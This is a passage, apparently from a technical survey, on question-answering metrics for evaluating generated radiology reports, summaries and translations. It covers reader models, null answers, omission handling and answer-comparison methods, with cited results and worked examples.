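Yuan and colleagues scored the same generated reports with Qwen3-Max and with two smaller models that anyone can run locally.

| Model | Chest: correlation with Qwen3-Max | Chest: average score | Abdomen: correlation with Qwen3-Max | Abdomen: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | – | 15.8 | – | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.91 | 15.9 | 0.98 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8b | 0.86 | 15.0 | 0.95 | 24.6 |

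The smaller models are good enough for many purposes, but a Pearson correlation of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variation between reports unexplained. So I would be more cautious about using the 8-billion-parameter model to judge a single report than to estimate an average.

Changing the model that reads the answers can also shift the average score. On abdominal reports, the average was 22.4 with Qwen3-Max and 24.6 with the other model, so scores from different readers are not interchangeable. The swap also changed the model that compares the answers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

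A more direct test gives the reader model the reference instead of the candidate. Every gold answer comes from the reference, so any shortfall in the score must come from the reader, a faulty question or the answer comparison. Even a flawless candidate would lose about as much, so the result is a practical ceiling for the metric. The smallest reader that Shi and colleagues tested scored only about 0.7 on the reference reports, which means a perfect report would lose almost a third of its score. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters scored above 0.95, not far behind the 27-billion-parameter model.

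Answers are unusually easy to read out of the reference because the gold answers use its wording. The paraphrased reports in CT-FineBench are a harder test because they should contain the same facts in different words. Even with Qwen3-Max, they scored 74.5 on chest scans and 86.9 on abdominal scans. Errors by the model that wrote the paraphrases may explain some of the missing points, but a candidate with every fact right could evidently still score well below 100.

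*Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* also has the reader answer the questions from the reference, but uses those answers as the new gold answers. Both sets of answers then come from the same model and tend to have the same style, which makes them easier to compare. But if the reader makes the same mistake on both texts, its wrong answers will match.

### Do different readers agree?

Raha and colleagues chose the reader for the Cross-Examination Framework by comparing five language models with each other. Each model wrote ten questions per text, and all five answered every question from the text it was based on. Let $A_i(q)$ be model $i$'s answer to question $q$, and let $d_i(q)$ be the share of the other four models that answer $q$ differently. The *disagreement rate* $D_i$ is the average of $d_i(q)$ over $Q_i$, the questions that model $i$ wrote:

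$$D_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{q \in Q_i}\, d_i(q)$$

The *deviation score* $V_i$ is the share of all the questions, $Q$, on which model $i$ departs from the majority answer $A^*(q)$:

$$V_i = \frac{\left|\{\,q \in Q : A_i(q) \ne A^*(q)\,\}\right|}{|Q|}$$

The disagreement rate mostly measures question writing, because it is high when a model writes questions that other models answer differently. A model that often departs from the majority answer gets a high deviation score, which is more a measure of reading. The values below appear to be percentages and are for doctor-patient conversations and for Tigrinya, a language with little training data.

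| Model | Disagreement, clinical | Deviation, clinical | Disagreement, Tigrinya | Deviation, Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 14.61 | 1.14 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.45 | 0.52 | 17.92 | 5.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.97 | 0.75 | 21.24 | 11.79 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.69 | 1.09 | 23.84 | 4.05 |

Raha and colleagues selected DeepSeek-V3, which was the most stable overall. Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, did better on the clinical conversations than Qwen3, with 235 billion, so size alone doesn't explain the ranking.

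The low clinical values are less impressive than they look, because each question was supposed to have the answer "yes" in the text it came from. Five models that always answered "yes" would agree perfectly. These measures don't test the real task, which is to answer the questions from a different text, where facts may be missing or wrong. Agreement also doesn't establish that an answer is correct.

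### What it costs

CT-FineBench evaluates 0.42 chest reports per second with Qwen3-8b and 0.11 with Qwen3-32b on a single A800 data-centre graphics processor. The 1,564 chest reports take about one hour with the smaller model and four with the larger. It evaluates abdominal reports faster, at 1.85 and 0.48 per second, mainly because they have about a quarter as many questions.

The Cross-Examination Framework costs about half a US cent per text pair with GPT-5-mini, roughly six times as much as GEMBA-MQM, a metric that has a language model classify translation errors directly. Answering accounts for about 90% of the input tokens because the framework sends the whole text again with every question. Raha and colleagues suggest answering all the questions in one step, which would be much cheaper. But one question could then reveal the answer to another, as "Where is the nodule?" does for "Is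 there a nodule?"

### Answering from memory

A model may answer a question from what it learned in training instead of from the candidate. Emphysema, for example, normally shows up on CT as areas of low density. If a candidate mentions emphysema but not its density, the model could still answer "low", and the candidate would get credit for a fact it doesn't contain.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested what models do when a text contradicts their memory. Each model received a false statement, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, followed by a question about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in the text 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In these conversations, the models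 were more likely to keep their own answer if the fact was well known. A metric should therefore start a new conversation for each candidate.

These results are reassuring about contradictions, where the candidate text at least contains an answer for the model to copy. The experiment doesn't cover omissions like the emphysema example, where the text contains no answer.

The usual precaution is to instruct the model to use only the text. *SurveyBench* (2025), which quizzes a model on machine-written literature surveys, also requires supporting evidence with each answer, so that a later step can check it. Another precaution is to remove questions that a model can answer without the text, as ReportQA does. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long contexts, uses three models for this and flags a question if at least two answer it correctly. Because the models can decline to answer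 and one correct answer is not enough to flag a question, a lucky guess is less likely to eliminate a sound question than it would be with a single judge.

*ConSens* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) checks the answer after the model has given it. It measures the answer's *perplexity*, or how unexpected its words are to a language model, with and without the text. If the text makes the answer much less surprising, the answer probably depends on the text. If the text makes little difference, the result is harder to interpret, because an answer that is predictable without the text can still come from it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) instead changes the training, removing cues about specific entities so that the model memorises fewer facts about them. The resulting models were better than ordinary ones at answering questions from a supplied text. APES (2019) used a similar idea,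 replacing names with codes.

### Answering from the wrong place

A reader can also take a matching answer from the wrong passage. Suppose the reference reports a 12 mm lung nodule, and the candidate mentions a lung nodule without giving its size, but also mentions a 12 mm liver cyst. If the reader returns "12 mm" for the nodule, the omission is scored as a correct answer. Fabbri and colleagues describe this problem in news summaries, where the same phrase can occur in both texts but in different contexts. Answer comparison cannot catch the mistake because the two answers are identical. Requiring the reader to quote the whole sentence would at least make the mistake visible.

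The wording of the question can also mislead a reader. When a translation turned bats into mice, the questions about bats still got a "yes". Shi and colleagues found a related effect in models that interpret scans. When given no image, models writing a whole report tended to treat most findings as absent, while models answering specific questions leaned slightly towards treating them as present. Shi and colleagues suspect that the questions suggest an abnormality. It is unclear whether readers of text share this bias, but an open question such as "What is the margin of the nodule like?" presupposes a nodule, and the example values in CT-FineBench's prompt supply ready-made answers.

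The reader can overlook details in a long text. This matters little when the candidate is a short summary or a radiology report, but it matters more when the questions come from the candidate and the reader has to search a long source. *SurveyBench* handles long texts by having a model pick the relevant sections from an outline before another step answers the question. If that model picks the wrong sections, the reader will find no answer even if the full text contains one.

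## What does it mean when the candidate gives no answer?

A reader that can only copy spans always returns something. If it were asked about the density of the nodule in the small example, which the candidate does not mention, it would return the highest-scoring span, perhaps "smooth". Such an answer often does little harm because it does not match the gold answer and gets no credit. But some forced answers match by chance, and the omission then counts as a correct answer. For example, if the candidate omits the size of a lung nodule but reports a liver cyst of the same size, the reader may return the size of the cyst. Chance matches are most likely for attributes with few possible values, such as side (left or right).

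*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) described this weakness in question-answering models generally. The models could often find an answer that was in the passage, but made unreliable guesses when it wasn't. Existing datasets had either no unanswerable questions or computer-generated ones that were easy to spot. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore had crowd workers write more than 50,000 questions that look answerable from a given paragraph but are not, and added them to the SQuAD dataset to make SQuAD 2.0. A strong model of the time scored 86% F1 on the old version and 66% on the new one. People score 89.5% on the new version, according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021).

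SQuAD 2.0 made it normal to train reading comprehension models to give a null answer. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey, accordingly divides the task into detecting whether the passage contains an answer and, if it does, extracting it.

### The threshold

A common way to add a null answer to a span-copying reader is to give it a score of its own. The program puts a special marker in front of the text, with vector $h_0$, and training teaches the model to choose this marker as both the start and the end of the answer when the text has none. With the same vectors $a$ and $b$ that score ordinary spans, the rule is

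$$s_{\text{null}} = a\cdot h_0 + b\cdot h_0, \qquad \text{answer only if } \max_{i\le j}\,\text{score}(i,j) > s_{\text{null}} + \tau$$

Raising the threshold $\tau$ produces more null answers, so the reader returns fewer spurious answers but misses more answers that are in the text. QAEval's reader returns the span or the null answer, whichever is more probable, which is equivalent to setting $\tau$ to zero.

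The best threshold depends on how many questions have an answer. Half do in the SQuAD 2.0 data that Deutsch and colleagues used for comparison, but only 14.2% do in their sample of summaries from TAC 2008, so the threshold for answering should be higher there. If the difference between the two scores were a well-calibrated log-odds, and nothing else changed between the datasets, the threshold would have to rise by ln(0.858/0.142), or about 1.8. Real scores are rarely that well calibrated, so it is safer to tune $\tau$ on a sample of questions and candidates like those the metric will evaluate.

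A prompted language model usually has no such number to adjust, and the wording of the prompt takes its place. In the Cross-Examination Framework, a stricter or looser instruction would presumably change how often the reader replies "IDK".

### How current systems record a missing answer

The newer metrics all have a null answer, but they treat it differently.

| System | Null answer | Effect of a null answer | Effect of a wrong answer |
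|---|---|---|---|
| CT-FineBench | [NULL] | Scores 0, as an omission | Scores 0 |
| ReportQA | "Insufficient information" | Counts as incorrect if the reference reports the finding | Counts as incorrect |
| Cross-Examination Framework | "IDK" | Lowers Coverage | "No" lowers Conformity |

Shi and colleagues added their option to discourage the reader from guessing when a report lacks the evidence. In ReportQA, a null answer can affect the score on more than one question. If the reader fails to confirm that a finding from the reference is present, every other question about that finding also counts as wrong. For findings absent from the reference, the metric penalizes the reader only for answering that they are present, so a candidate can leave them out without lowering its score.

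The Cross-Examination Framework pairs Coverage with Conformity, the percentage of source-derived questions that do not get a "no". Together, the two scores show whether a candidate lost points through omissions or contradictions. CT-FineBench's total doesn't separate omissions from contradictions, but the individual answers do, because [NULL] and "smooth" remain distinct in the output.

### How hard the decision is

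Deutsch and colleagues also used their human annotations to test how well the reader distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The F1 below combines precision, the share of questions the reader answered that were answerable, and recall, the share of answerable questions that it answered. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated F1 of a reader that never returns a null answer.

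| Dataset | Answerable questions | F1 of QAEval's reader | F1 without null answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 92.0 | 66.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 36.3% | 75.3 | 53.3 |
| TAC 2008 | 14.2% | 52.4 | 24.9 |

The reader does much better than one that always answers, but on TAC it is far below its usual level. Part of the drop occurs because few TAC questions are answerable. For example, with invented error rates, a reader might find the answers to 85% of answerable questions and wrongly answer 10% of unanswerable ones. If 142 of 1,000 questions are answerable, as on TAC, it returns about 121 correct answers and 86 spurious ones. About 42% of its answers are then spurious, and its F1 is 69. If half of the questions were answerable, it would return 475 answers, only 50 of them spurious, and its F1 would be 87.

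The illustrative reader loses 18 points of F1 without getting worse at its task, but QAEval's reader lost nearly 40, so it probably did get worse. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two summary datasets comes from wording. The CNN/DailyMail summaries are worded much like their references, so a question made from the reference shares many words with the candidate, and the reader can more easily detect that an answer is there. The TAC summaries each draw on several articles and share less wording with their references.

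These errors matter a good deal when scoring a single text. A TAC reference yields about 29 questions, and a typical candidate can answer only about four of them. At the error rates in the illustration, the reader would add two or three spurious answers. Most would not match the gold answer, but some may still earn credit if the comparison gives partial credit for shared words. Even a spurious answer that earns no credit makes an omission look like a contradiction.

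### Language models that answer anyway

Large language models may also answer from memory when the text is silent. In a shared task on answering questions from supplied texts, Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, deliberately paired some questions with the wrong text. One question asked how genetically modified bacteria produce human insulin, but the text was about a Czech party's election committee. Three systems responded in three ways:

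- GPT-4.1-nano replied that the text did not provide the information.
- A fine-tuned Llama-3-8b explained how bacteria produce insulin.
- A combination of Llama-2-7b and a small DeepSeek model described the duties of the election committee.

The last response is the kind of forced guess that span-copying readers make. The insulin explanation is a bigger problem for a metric because it may well be correct, and would then match a gold answer on the subject. A judge model, Gemma-3-27b, gave it 95 points out of 100, although the task required answers from the text. The same judge gave 100 to the refusal and 0 to the description of the committee.

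These models were small, and larger current ones probably decline to answer more reliably. The test was also easy because it paired unrelated topics, insulin and election committees. It is much harder to recognise that a report describing a nodule's size and margin doesn't answer a question about its density.

Good test questions of this kind are hard to generate automatically. When Raha and colleagues asked a model for questions that a text could not answer, most of the results did have a "yes" or "no" answer. One alternative is to take an ordinary question, delete every mention of its answer from the reference, and check whether the reader now returns a null answer. The remaining text would still be about the same patient and findings, as it is in a candidate with a real omission.

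### What happens without the null answer

QAFactEval provides the most direct evidence of what a null answer contributes. Its reader looks for the answers in the article, so a null answer suggests that the article does not support the summary, and the metric scores the question 0. Fabbri and colleagues tested a version without this penalty, which always used the reader's most probable answer, even when the reader had classified the question as unanswerable. Balanced accuracy fell from 77.5 to 72.1. When they also removed the filter for faulty questions, it fell to 67.4.

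Answer comparison alone often catches a summary that contains something entirely foreign to the article, because a guess at the missing information won't match the summary. The penalty is needed when the summary puts a phrase from the article in the wrong context. Suppose an article reports that a company's director visited Berlin and that the company will open a new office, without saying where. If the summary places the new office in Berlin, the question will be "Where will the company open a new office?" A reader forced to answer will probably return "Berlin", the only place in the article, and the invented fact will get full marks.

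Fabbri and colleagues also tried using the null decision alone, scoring each question 1 if it could be answered from the article and 0 if not. This version ignored what the answers were and still reached 73.3. On these datasets, much of the evidence about a summary's consistency evidently comes from whether the article contains an answer at all.

The penalty also makes the metric too harsh on some correct sentences, because the reader can wrongly judge a question to be unanswerable. One article reported that the heavy metal band Twisted Sister would perform two shows in honor of a man named Pero. The summary correctly stated, "The band will perform two shows", but the reader judged the question "Who will perform two shows?" to be unanswerable, and the sentence scored 0. If forced to answer, the reader would have returned "Twisted Sister", which the comparison model rated 0.80 against the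 gold answer "the band". Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the question was too general or that noise in the article confused the reader. Despite such errors, the accuracy figures show that the penalty improves the metric overall.

### Why a null answer appears

A null answer from the candidate is strong evidence of an omission only after other explanations have been ruled out. The table lists six causes and a check for each.

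| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| True omission | The reference has "solid nodule", the candidate only "nodule" | The other checks find no answer and no excuse |
| Different wording | The question has "cardiomegaly", the candidate "enlarged heart" | Reword the question with synonyms |
| Implied answer | The question is about pneumonia, and the candidate has "no acute cardiopulmonary process" | Test whether the candidate implies the gold answer |
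| Normal finding left out by convention | The reference has "no pneumothorax", and the candidate does not mention it | Look at the gold answer and the reason for the scan |
| Faulty question | The question asks for a size that the reference does not give | Put the question to the reference |
| Reader's miss | The candidate states the answer plainly | Use a stronger reader, or a second one |

The easiest check is to try answering the question from the reference, since a program can do this once for all candidates. But a faulty question can pass this check. For example, a question about an unnamed "he" may be easy to answer from the reference because the words match, but have no clear answer in a candidate that mentions two men.

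Questions written by people have such defects too. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) analysed 800 unanswerable questions in six languages from two public datasets, and distinguished invalid questions from those whose answers were merely missing. Some invalid questions were too vague to interpret, and others had a false premise. The creators of one of the datasets, Natural Questions, had marked 14% of all its questions as bad.

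A question can also have a false premise when each text is clear on its own. If the reference describes a left pleural effusion and the candidate has "no pleural effusion", the question "On which side is the effusion?" is sound for the reference but has a false premise for the candidate. The reader should return a null answer, even though the candidate contradicts the reference. This one contradiction produces a wrong answer on whether the effusion exists and a null answer to every question about its attributes. A program that counts nulls as omissions would report several omissions that all result from the same false statement.

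Contradictions can also turn into null answers in yes-or-no systems. In the French translation that turned bats into mice, the common and soprano pipistrelles, two species of bat, became "common mice" and "long-winged mice". When asked whether the study included pipistrelles, the reader returned "IDK". The framework recorded a gap in Coverage and gave the translation a perfect Conformity score, even though it named the wrong animals. The translation also moved a bat reserve from Scotland to England. When asked about a reserve in England, the reader of the original article returned "IDK" instead of "no". A reserve in Scotland does not strictly rule out another in England, but the article described the Scottish one as the organisation's only reserve of this kind in its own country, and a human checker would have recognised the error.

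Implied answers are difficult because people disagree about them too. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians judged whether a summary directly stated, indirectly reflected or omitted the content of each of 300 sentences from hospital records. They disagreed on 57 sentences, and 33 of these disagreements were about whether the content was omitted or indirectly reflected. A stronger reader can't remove that uncertainty, so a designer has to decide how much inference the reader may make and put the rule into the prompt.

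### Normal findings that nobody mentions

Radiologists do not list everything that is normal. In *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that a radiologist could report a normal chest X-ray as "No acute cardiopulmonary process" or as "No radiographic evidence for pneumonia". The radiologist chooses largely based on the *indication*, the stated reason for the scan, because the image alone gives no reason to prefer either.

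Nguyen and colleagues measured this on about 372,000 chest X-ray reports, using a program to label the conditions each report mentioned. They excluded reports that described a condition as present or uncertain, then calculated how often the rest explicitly ruled it out.

| Condition | Ruled out when the indication mentions it | Ruled out otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 42.7% | 9.1% |
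| Pneumonia | 25.0% | 8.9% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 23.4% | 8.0% |
| Cardiomegaly | 6.2% | 5.8% |

Even when a doctor had asked about a condition, most reports that didn't find it did not explicitly rule it out. If the reference contains "no pneumothorax" and the candidate doesn't mention pneumothorax, the null answer may reflect only a difference in style. The omission is more serious if the doctor ordered the scan to check for a pneumothorax, because the candidate then fails to answer the doctor's question. A report generator that receives the image without the doctor's reason for the scan cannot distinguish these cases.

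The two radiology benchmarks avoid much of this problem through their choice of questions. Yuan and colleagues draw CT-FineBench's attribute questions only from findings that the reference describes as present. ReportQA's extraction prompt discards routine descriptions of normal anatomy, such as a well-filled bladder. As a result, neither benchmark gives a candidate much credit for explicitly ruling out the condition the doctor was worried about.

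### Should an omission cost as much as an error?

QAEval and CT-FineBench score a null answer 0, the same as a completely wrong answer. The argument is that questions drawn from the reference measure how much of the reference the candidate preserved. If the size in the reference is "12 mm", a candidate with "10 mm" and a candidate with no size have both failed to preserve it. Equal scores also make the metric less sensitive to mistakes by the question-answering model, because the total stays the same if the model confuses an omission with a contradiction.

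The argument for penalizing errors more heavily is that people act on what they read. A doctor who finds no size in the report can look at the scan or call the radiologist, but one who reads a wrong size has no reason to do either. Equal scores also reward guessing. Suppose a correct statement earns 1 point, an omission earns 0 and an error costs $c$ points. A system that is right with probability $p$ gains on average from making the statement if

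$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 0$, as in CT-FineBench, guessing a nodule's size raises the expected score, however small the chance of being right. With $c = 1$, guessing raises it only if the system is right more than half the time, and with $c = 3$, only if it is right more than three quarters of the time.

But a heavy penalty for errors favors reports that leave things out, and some omissions are very hard to notice. It is easy to see that a report gives no size for a nodule it mentions, but if the nodule itself is left out, nothing in the report shows that it is missing. Lin and colleagues similarly note that a checker can test each claim in a summary of hospital records against the record, but has to review the whole record to find what the summary lacks. Omissions also seem to be more common than unsupported statements. Lin and colleagues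 cite an evaluation of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. In another evaluation, of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, the gap was much smaller, with omissions in 47% of summaries and unsupported statements in 42%.

No single value of $c$ suits both a missing size and a missing tumor. Reporting omissions and contradictions separately, as the Cross-Examination Framework does, at least lets users decide how to weigh them. But the separate scores still affect each other. Raha and colleagues had systems translate English news into Tigrinya and back, then compared the result with the original. The translation model NLLB-3.3B scored 93.0 on Coverage and 95.8 on Conformity. Gemma-3-4b scored only 31.8 on Coverage but slightly higher on Conformity, at 96.9. Gemma's version had lost about two thirds of the content, which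 therefore could not contradict the original. Among only the questions answered "yes" or "no", the order is reversed, with about 10% answered "no" for Gemma and 4.5% for NLLB. Conformity is therefore hard to interpret without Coverage.

### Omissions that don't matter

A summary has to leave things out. When Raha and colleagues scored summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles against the articles, Coverage ranged from 42 to 59 across the models they tested. Many of the null answers behind those figures probably come from sensible omissions. Scoring against a human-written reference summary reduces this problem because someone has already chosen what to include, but two good summaries can still differ in content.

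Some recent systems look for important omissions without asking questions. OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues, checks machine-written summaries of hospital stays before any human reference exists. It first estimates the *salience* of each sentence in the patient's record, meaning the probability that a clinician would include its content in the summary. The model was trained on past admissions and their clinician-written summaries. A language model then checks whether the new summary covers each of the 100 most salient sentences. The uncovered sentences are the candidate omissions.

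Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries, 250 in all. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of them clinically meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 28.4%. A pipeline that used a general language model to judge salience did worse, at 33.2% and 6.8%. So even after OmitEHR had selected for importance, neither clinician considered about 44% of the flagged omissions meaningful. The study didn't measure how many important omissions OmitEHR missed, which would have required the clinicians to read the complete records.

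*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) presents EmbedKDECheck, a less computationally demanding method. It represents the words of the source and the summary as vectors from a small language-processing model, then uses anomaly detection to find parts of the source that have no close counterpart in the summary. On an expert-validated French medical dataset, it performed satisfactorily compared with methods that rely on GPT models. As Lin and colleagues note, it does not estimate clinical importance, so it may not distinguish a missing allergy from a missing courtesy phrase.

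Both methods work without a reference and avoid faulty questions. Salience would also be useful in question-based metrics, most of which give a nodule's margin the same weight as its existence. But OmitEHR judges whole sentences, which is coarser than asking about single attributes, and its coverage scale has no label for a conflict. If the record gives a drug dose of 50 mg and the summary gives 25 mg, the record's sentence can only be labelled covered, partly covered or missing.

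## How is an extracted answer judged right or wrong?

A null answer normally scores 0 without any comparison. For other answers, the comparison has to ignore harmless differences in wording, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly", but catch small changes that alter the fact, such as "right lung" for "left lung".

### Exact match

The strictest method gives 1 point if the two answers are identical, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. That is enough for multiple-choice and yes-or-no answers.

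Exact match rejects many correct open answers. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806. The gold answer is "Napoleon's", so "Napoleon" scores 0. The researchers also asked human raters to compare gold answers with the outputs of several question-answering models, leaving out exact matches. The raters judged 55% of these pairs equivalent.

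### Counting shared words

Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. If the gold answer has $g$ words, the extracted answer has $e$ words, and they share $s$ words, then

$$P=\frac{s}{e},\qquad R=\frac{s}{g},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2s}{g+e}$$

If the gold answer is "left lung" and the extracted answer is "left lower lobe", they share one word, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4. The left lower lobe is part of the left lung, so the extracted answer agrees with the gold answer and is more specific. "Right lung" is wrong but scores higher, at 0.5.

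| Gold answer | Extracted answer | F1 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | 0 | Same meaning |
| Left lung | Left lower lobe | 0.40 | Compatible, more specific |
| Left lung | Right lung | 0.50 | Wrong side |
| Not calcified | Calcified | 0.67 | Opposite |
| 12 mm | 1.2 cm | 0 | Same size |
| 12 mm | 12 cm | 0.50 | Ten times too large |

In this small selection, chosen to expose the weakness, every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. Many programs delete common words before counting, which can make the problem worse. If "not" is one of the deleted words, "not calcified" and "calcified" become an exact match.

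Ordinary question-answering data contains similar cases. Bulian and colleagues found an F1 of 0.84 between "NP is not equal to co-NP" and "P is not equal to NP", which are different mathematical statements. They also warn against reading F1 as a degree of correctness, because raters judged some answers equivalent at every level of F1 above zero. Whether two answers match can also depend on the question. For example, "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" only if the question asks which teachers are retiring.

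F1 does particularly badly when the two answers come from different texts. On SQuAD 2.0, where both come from the same passage, QAEval's reader had an average F1 of 94.5. For summaries, where they do not, *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* compares the automatic scores with a researcher's judgement of the same answers:

| Dataset | Exact match | F1 | Right according to the researcher |
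|---|---|---|---|
| TAC 2008 | 30.5 | 47.2 | 84.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 33.2 | 52.0 | 86.3% |

An F1 of 47.2 is an average of partial credits, not the percentage of answers that passed. But the gap is still large, and most of the apparent reading errors in the automatic scores are actually errors in how the answers were compared.

### Scorers trained on human ratings

A language model can learn from human ratings how to compare answers. In *MOCHA*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 40,000 answers on a scale from 1 ("completely wrong") to 5 ("perfect"). They used these ratings to train LERC, a version of BERT that predicts the human rating from the passage, the question, the gold answer and the answer under evaluation. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and human ratings.

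LERC can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the gold answer. *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch and Roth, 2022) gives an example in which the gold answer is "emergency responders" and the extracted answer is "paramedics". Exact match and F1 give 0, BERTScore gives 0.20, and LERC gives 0.62.

Chen and colleagues tested LERC on each of their six datasets after training it on the other five. Its average Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.75, against 0.62 for METEOR, the best of the word-overlap metrics they tried, and 0.45 for BERTScore. They also wrote 200 pairs of similar answers, one clearly better than the other, to test negation, word meaning and who did what to whom. For example, if the gold answer is "be angry", then "Quinn will be mad at Skylar" is right and "Quinn will not be mad at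 Skylar" is wrong. LERC preferred the better answer in 80% of the pairs, where guessing would achieve 50%, but that is still a high error rate for such a test.

Measurements are another weak point. Chen and colleagues removed every pair of numeric answers from their most number-heavy dataset, because a number that differed from the correct answer there was always wrong. LERC therefore had little chance to learn that 11 mm is an acceptable match for 12 mm but 4 mm is not.

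The training labels also determine how a scorer treats extra detail. Bulian and colleagues told their raters to accept an answer if it conveyed at least the same relevant information as the gold answer and added nothing misleading or superfluous. This rule is deliberately one-sided, so a more informative answer can replace a vague gold answer but not the reverse. F1 can't make this distinction because it stays the same when the two answers are swapped. A BERT model trained on these judgements matched human raters better than F1 did.

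### Does one answer imply the other?

One statement (the premise) *entails* another (the hypothesis) when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Models that detect entailment usually choose between three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Honovich and colleagues used such a model in Q², the metric for dialogue systems. A phrase such as "LA" gives the model little context on its own, so they put the question before each answer. The premise is then "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? Los Angeles", and the hypothesis is the same question followed by "LA".

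Q² gives identical answers a score of 1. For other pairs, it gives 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction, and the word-overlap F1 of the two answers for a neutral verdict. On 600 dialogue responses, half of them consistent with their source text, Q² classified 77.3% correctly, compared with 73.1% using F1 alone. Most of the gain came from consistent responses that had scored low under F1 because of their wording. The share of consistent responses classified correctly rose from 55.2% to 67.9%, while the share of inconsistent responses classified correctly fell slightly, from 91% to 86.7%.

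The direction of the entailment test matters for "left lung" and "left lower lobe", because a nodule in the left lower lobe must be in the left lung, but one in the left lung need not be in the lower lobe. A metric that measures what the candidate kept should therefore use the extracted answer as the premise and the gold answer as the hypothesis. The opposite direction tests whether the reference supports the candidate's extra detail, and Q² uses it because its questions come from the generated text.

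An entailment model should handle synonyms and negation much better than word counting, provided its training covered the vocabulary. Honovich and colleagues' model was trained on general English sentence pairs, so it may well fail on a term like "cardiomegaly". When it returns "neutral", the method falls back to F1, which again mishandles synonyms and negation. Strict entailment also allows no tolerance in measurements, so an 11 mm nodule would not match a 12 mm one.

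### A language model with a rubric

CT-FineBench uses a large language model to compare the two answers. The model receives the question, both answers and written scoring instructions, and must return 1, 0.5 or 0.

| Score | Locations, categories and descriptions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same meaning, including synonyms, or a correct answer with more detail | Relative error below 10% |
| 0.5 | Correct but incomplete or too general | Relative error from 10% to below 30% |
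| 0 | Contradictory or unrelated information, or no answer | Relative error of 30% or more |

The extracted answer "enlarged heart" now gets full credit when the gold answer is "cardiomegaly", but "calcified" gets none when the gold answer is "not calcified". "Left lung" gets half a point when the gold answer is "left lower lobe", because it is correct but too general.

The scoring is less clear in the reverse case, where the answer is more specific than the reference. Yuan and colleagues describe "over-specified" answers as scoring 0.5, but their published prompt gives 1 to an answer that is correct and more specific. Since the judge follows the prompt, "left lower lobe" should get full credit when the reference answer is "left lung". However, the judge cannot check the added detail, because the prompt contains neither report. If the nodule is in the left upper lobe and the radiologist wrote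 only "left lung", the candidate report gets full credit for the wrong lobe.

For numbers, the judge first converts both answers to the same unit and then considers the relative error, which is the difference divided by the gold value. With a gold answer of 12 mm, the scores are:

- 1.1 cm is 11 mm, an error of 1/12 or 8.3%, and scores 1.
- 10 mm has an error of 2/12 or 16.7%, and scores 0.5.
- 8 mm has an error of 4/12 or 33.3%, and scores 0.

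This settles the nodule in the small example, where the candidate had 10 mm instead of 12 mm and so earns half a point.

The score jumps at each threshold. For the 12 mm nodule, an answer of 10.9 mm scores a full point and 10.7 mm scores half, and the score drops again between 8.5 mm and 8.3 mm. These differences are smaller than a radiologist would normally care about. Using relative error also makes the scoring much stricter, in millimetres, for small findings than for large ones. An answer of 4 mm for a 3 mm nodule is off by a third and scores 0, while an answer of 55 mm for a 60 mm mass scores 1.

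Clinical decisions can depend on other limits. Suppose a hospital orders follow-up scans for nodules of 6 mm or more. A candidate with 5.5 mm instead of 6 mm is off by only 8.3% and gets full credit, but the patient would miss the follow-up. A candidate with 15 mm instead of 20 mm loses half a point, though both sizes require a scan. Percentage error is even less suitable for density in Hounsfield units, a CT scale on which water is 0. If the gold value is 5 and the extracted value is 10, both are close to water, but the relative error is 100%.

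Yuan and colleagues call the numerical bands heuristic and note that anyone can change them by editing the prompt. Once a language model has found the numbers, an ordinary program could convert and divide them, which would prevent arithmetic mistakes. The program could also use absolute differences for small nodules and check whether the two values fall on the same side of a clinical limit.

### When the judge disagrees with the gold answer

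A language model acting as a judge is supposed to compare two answers, but what it learned in training about the right answer can interfere. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this interference in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced the gold answers to questions from four datasets with wrong ones and told 13 language models to grade against the gold answer they received. A model following this instruction should pass an answer that matches the replacement and fail the true answer.

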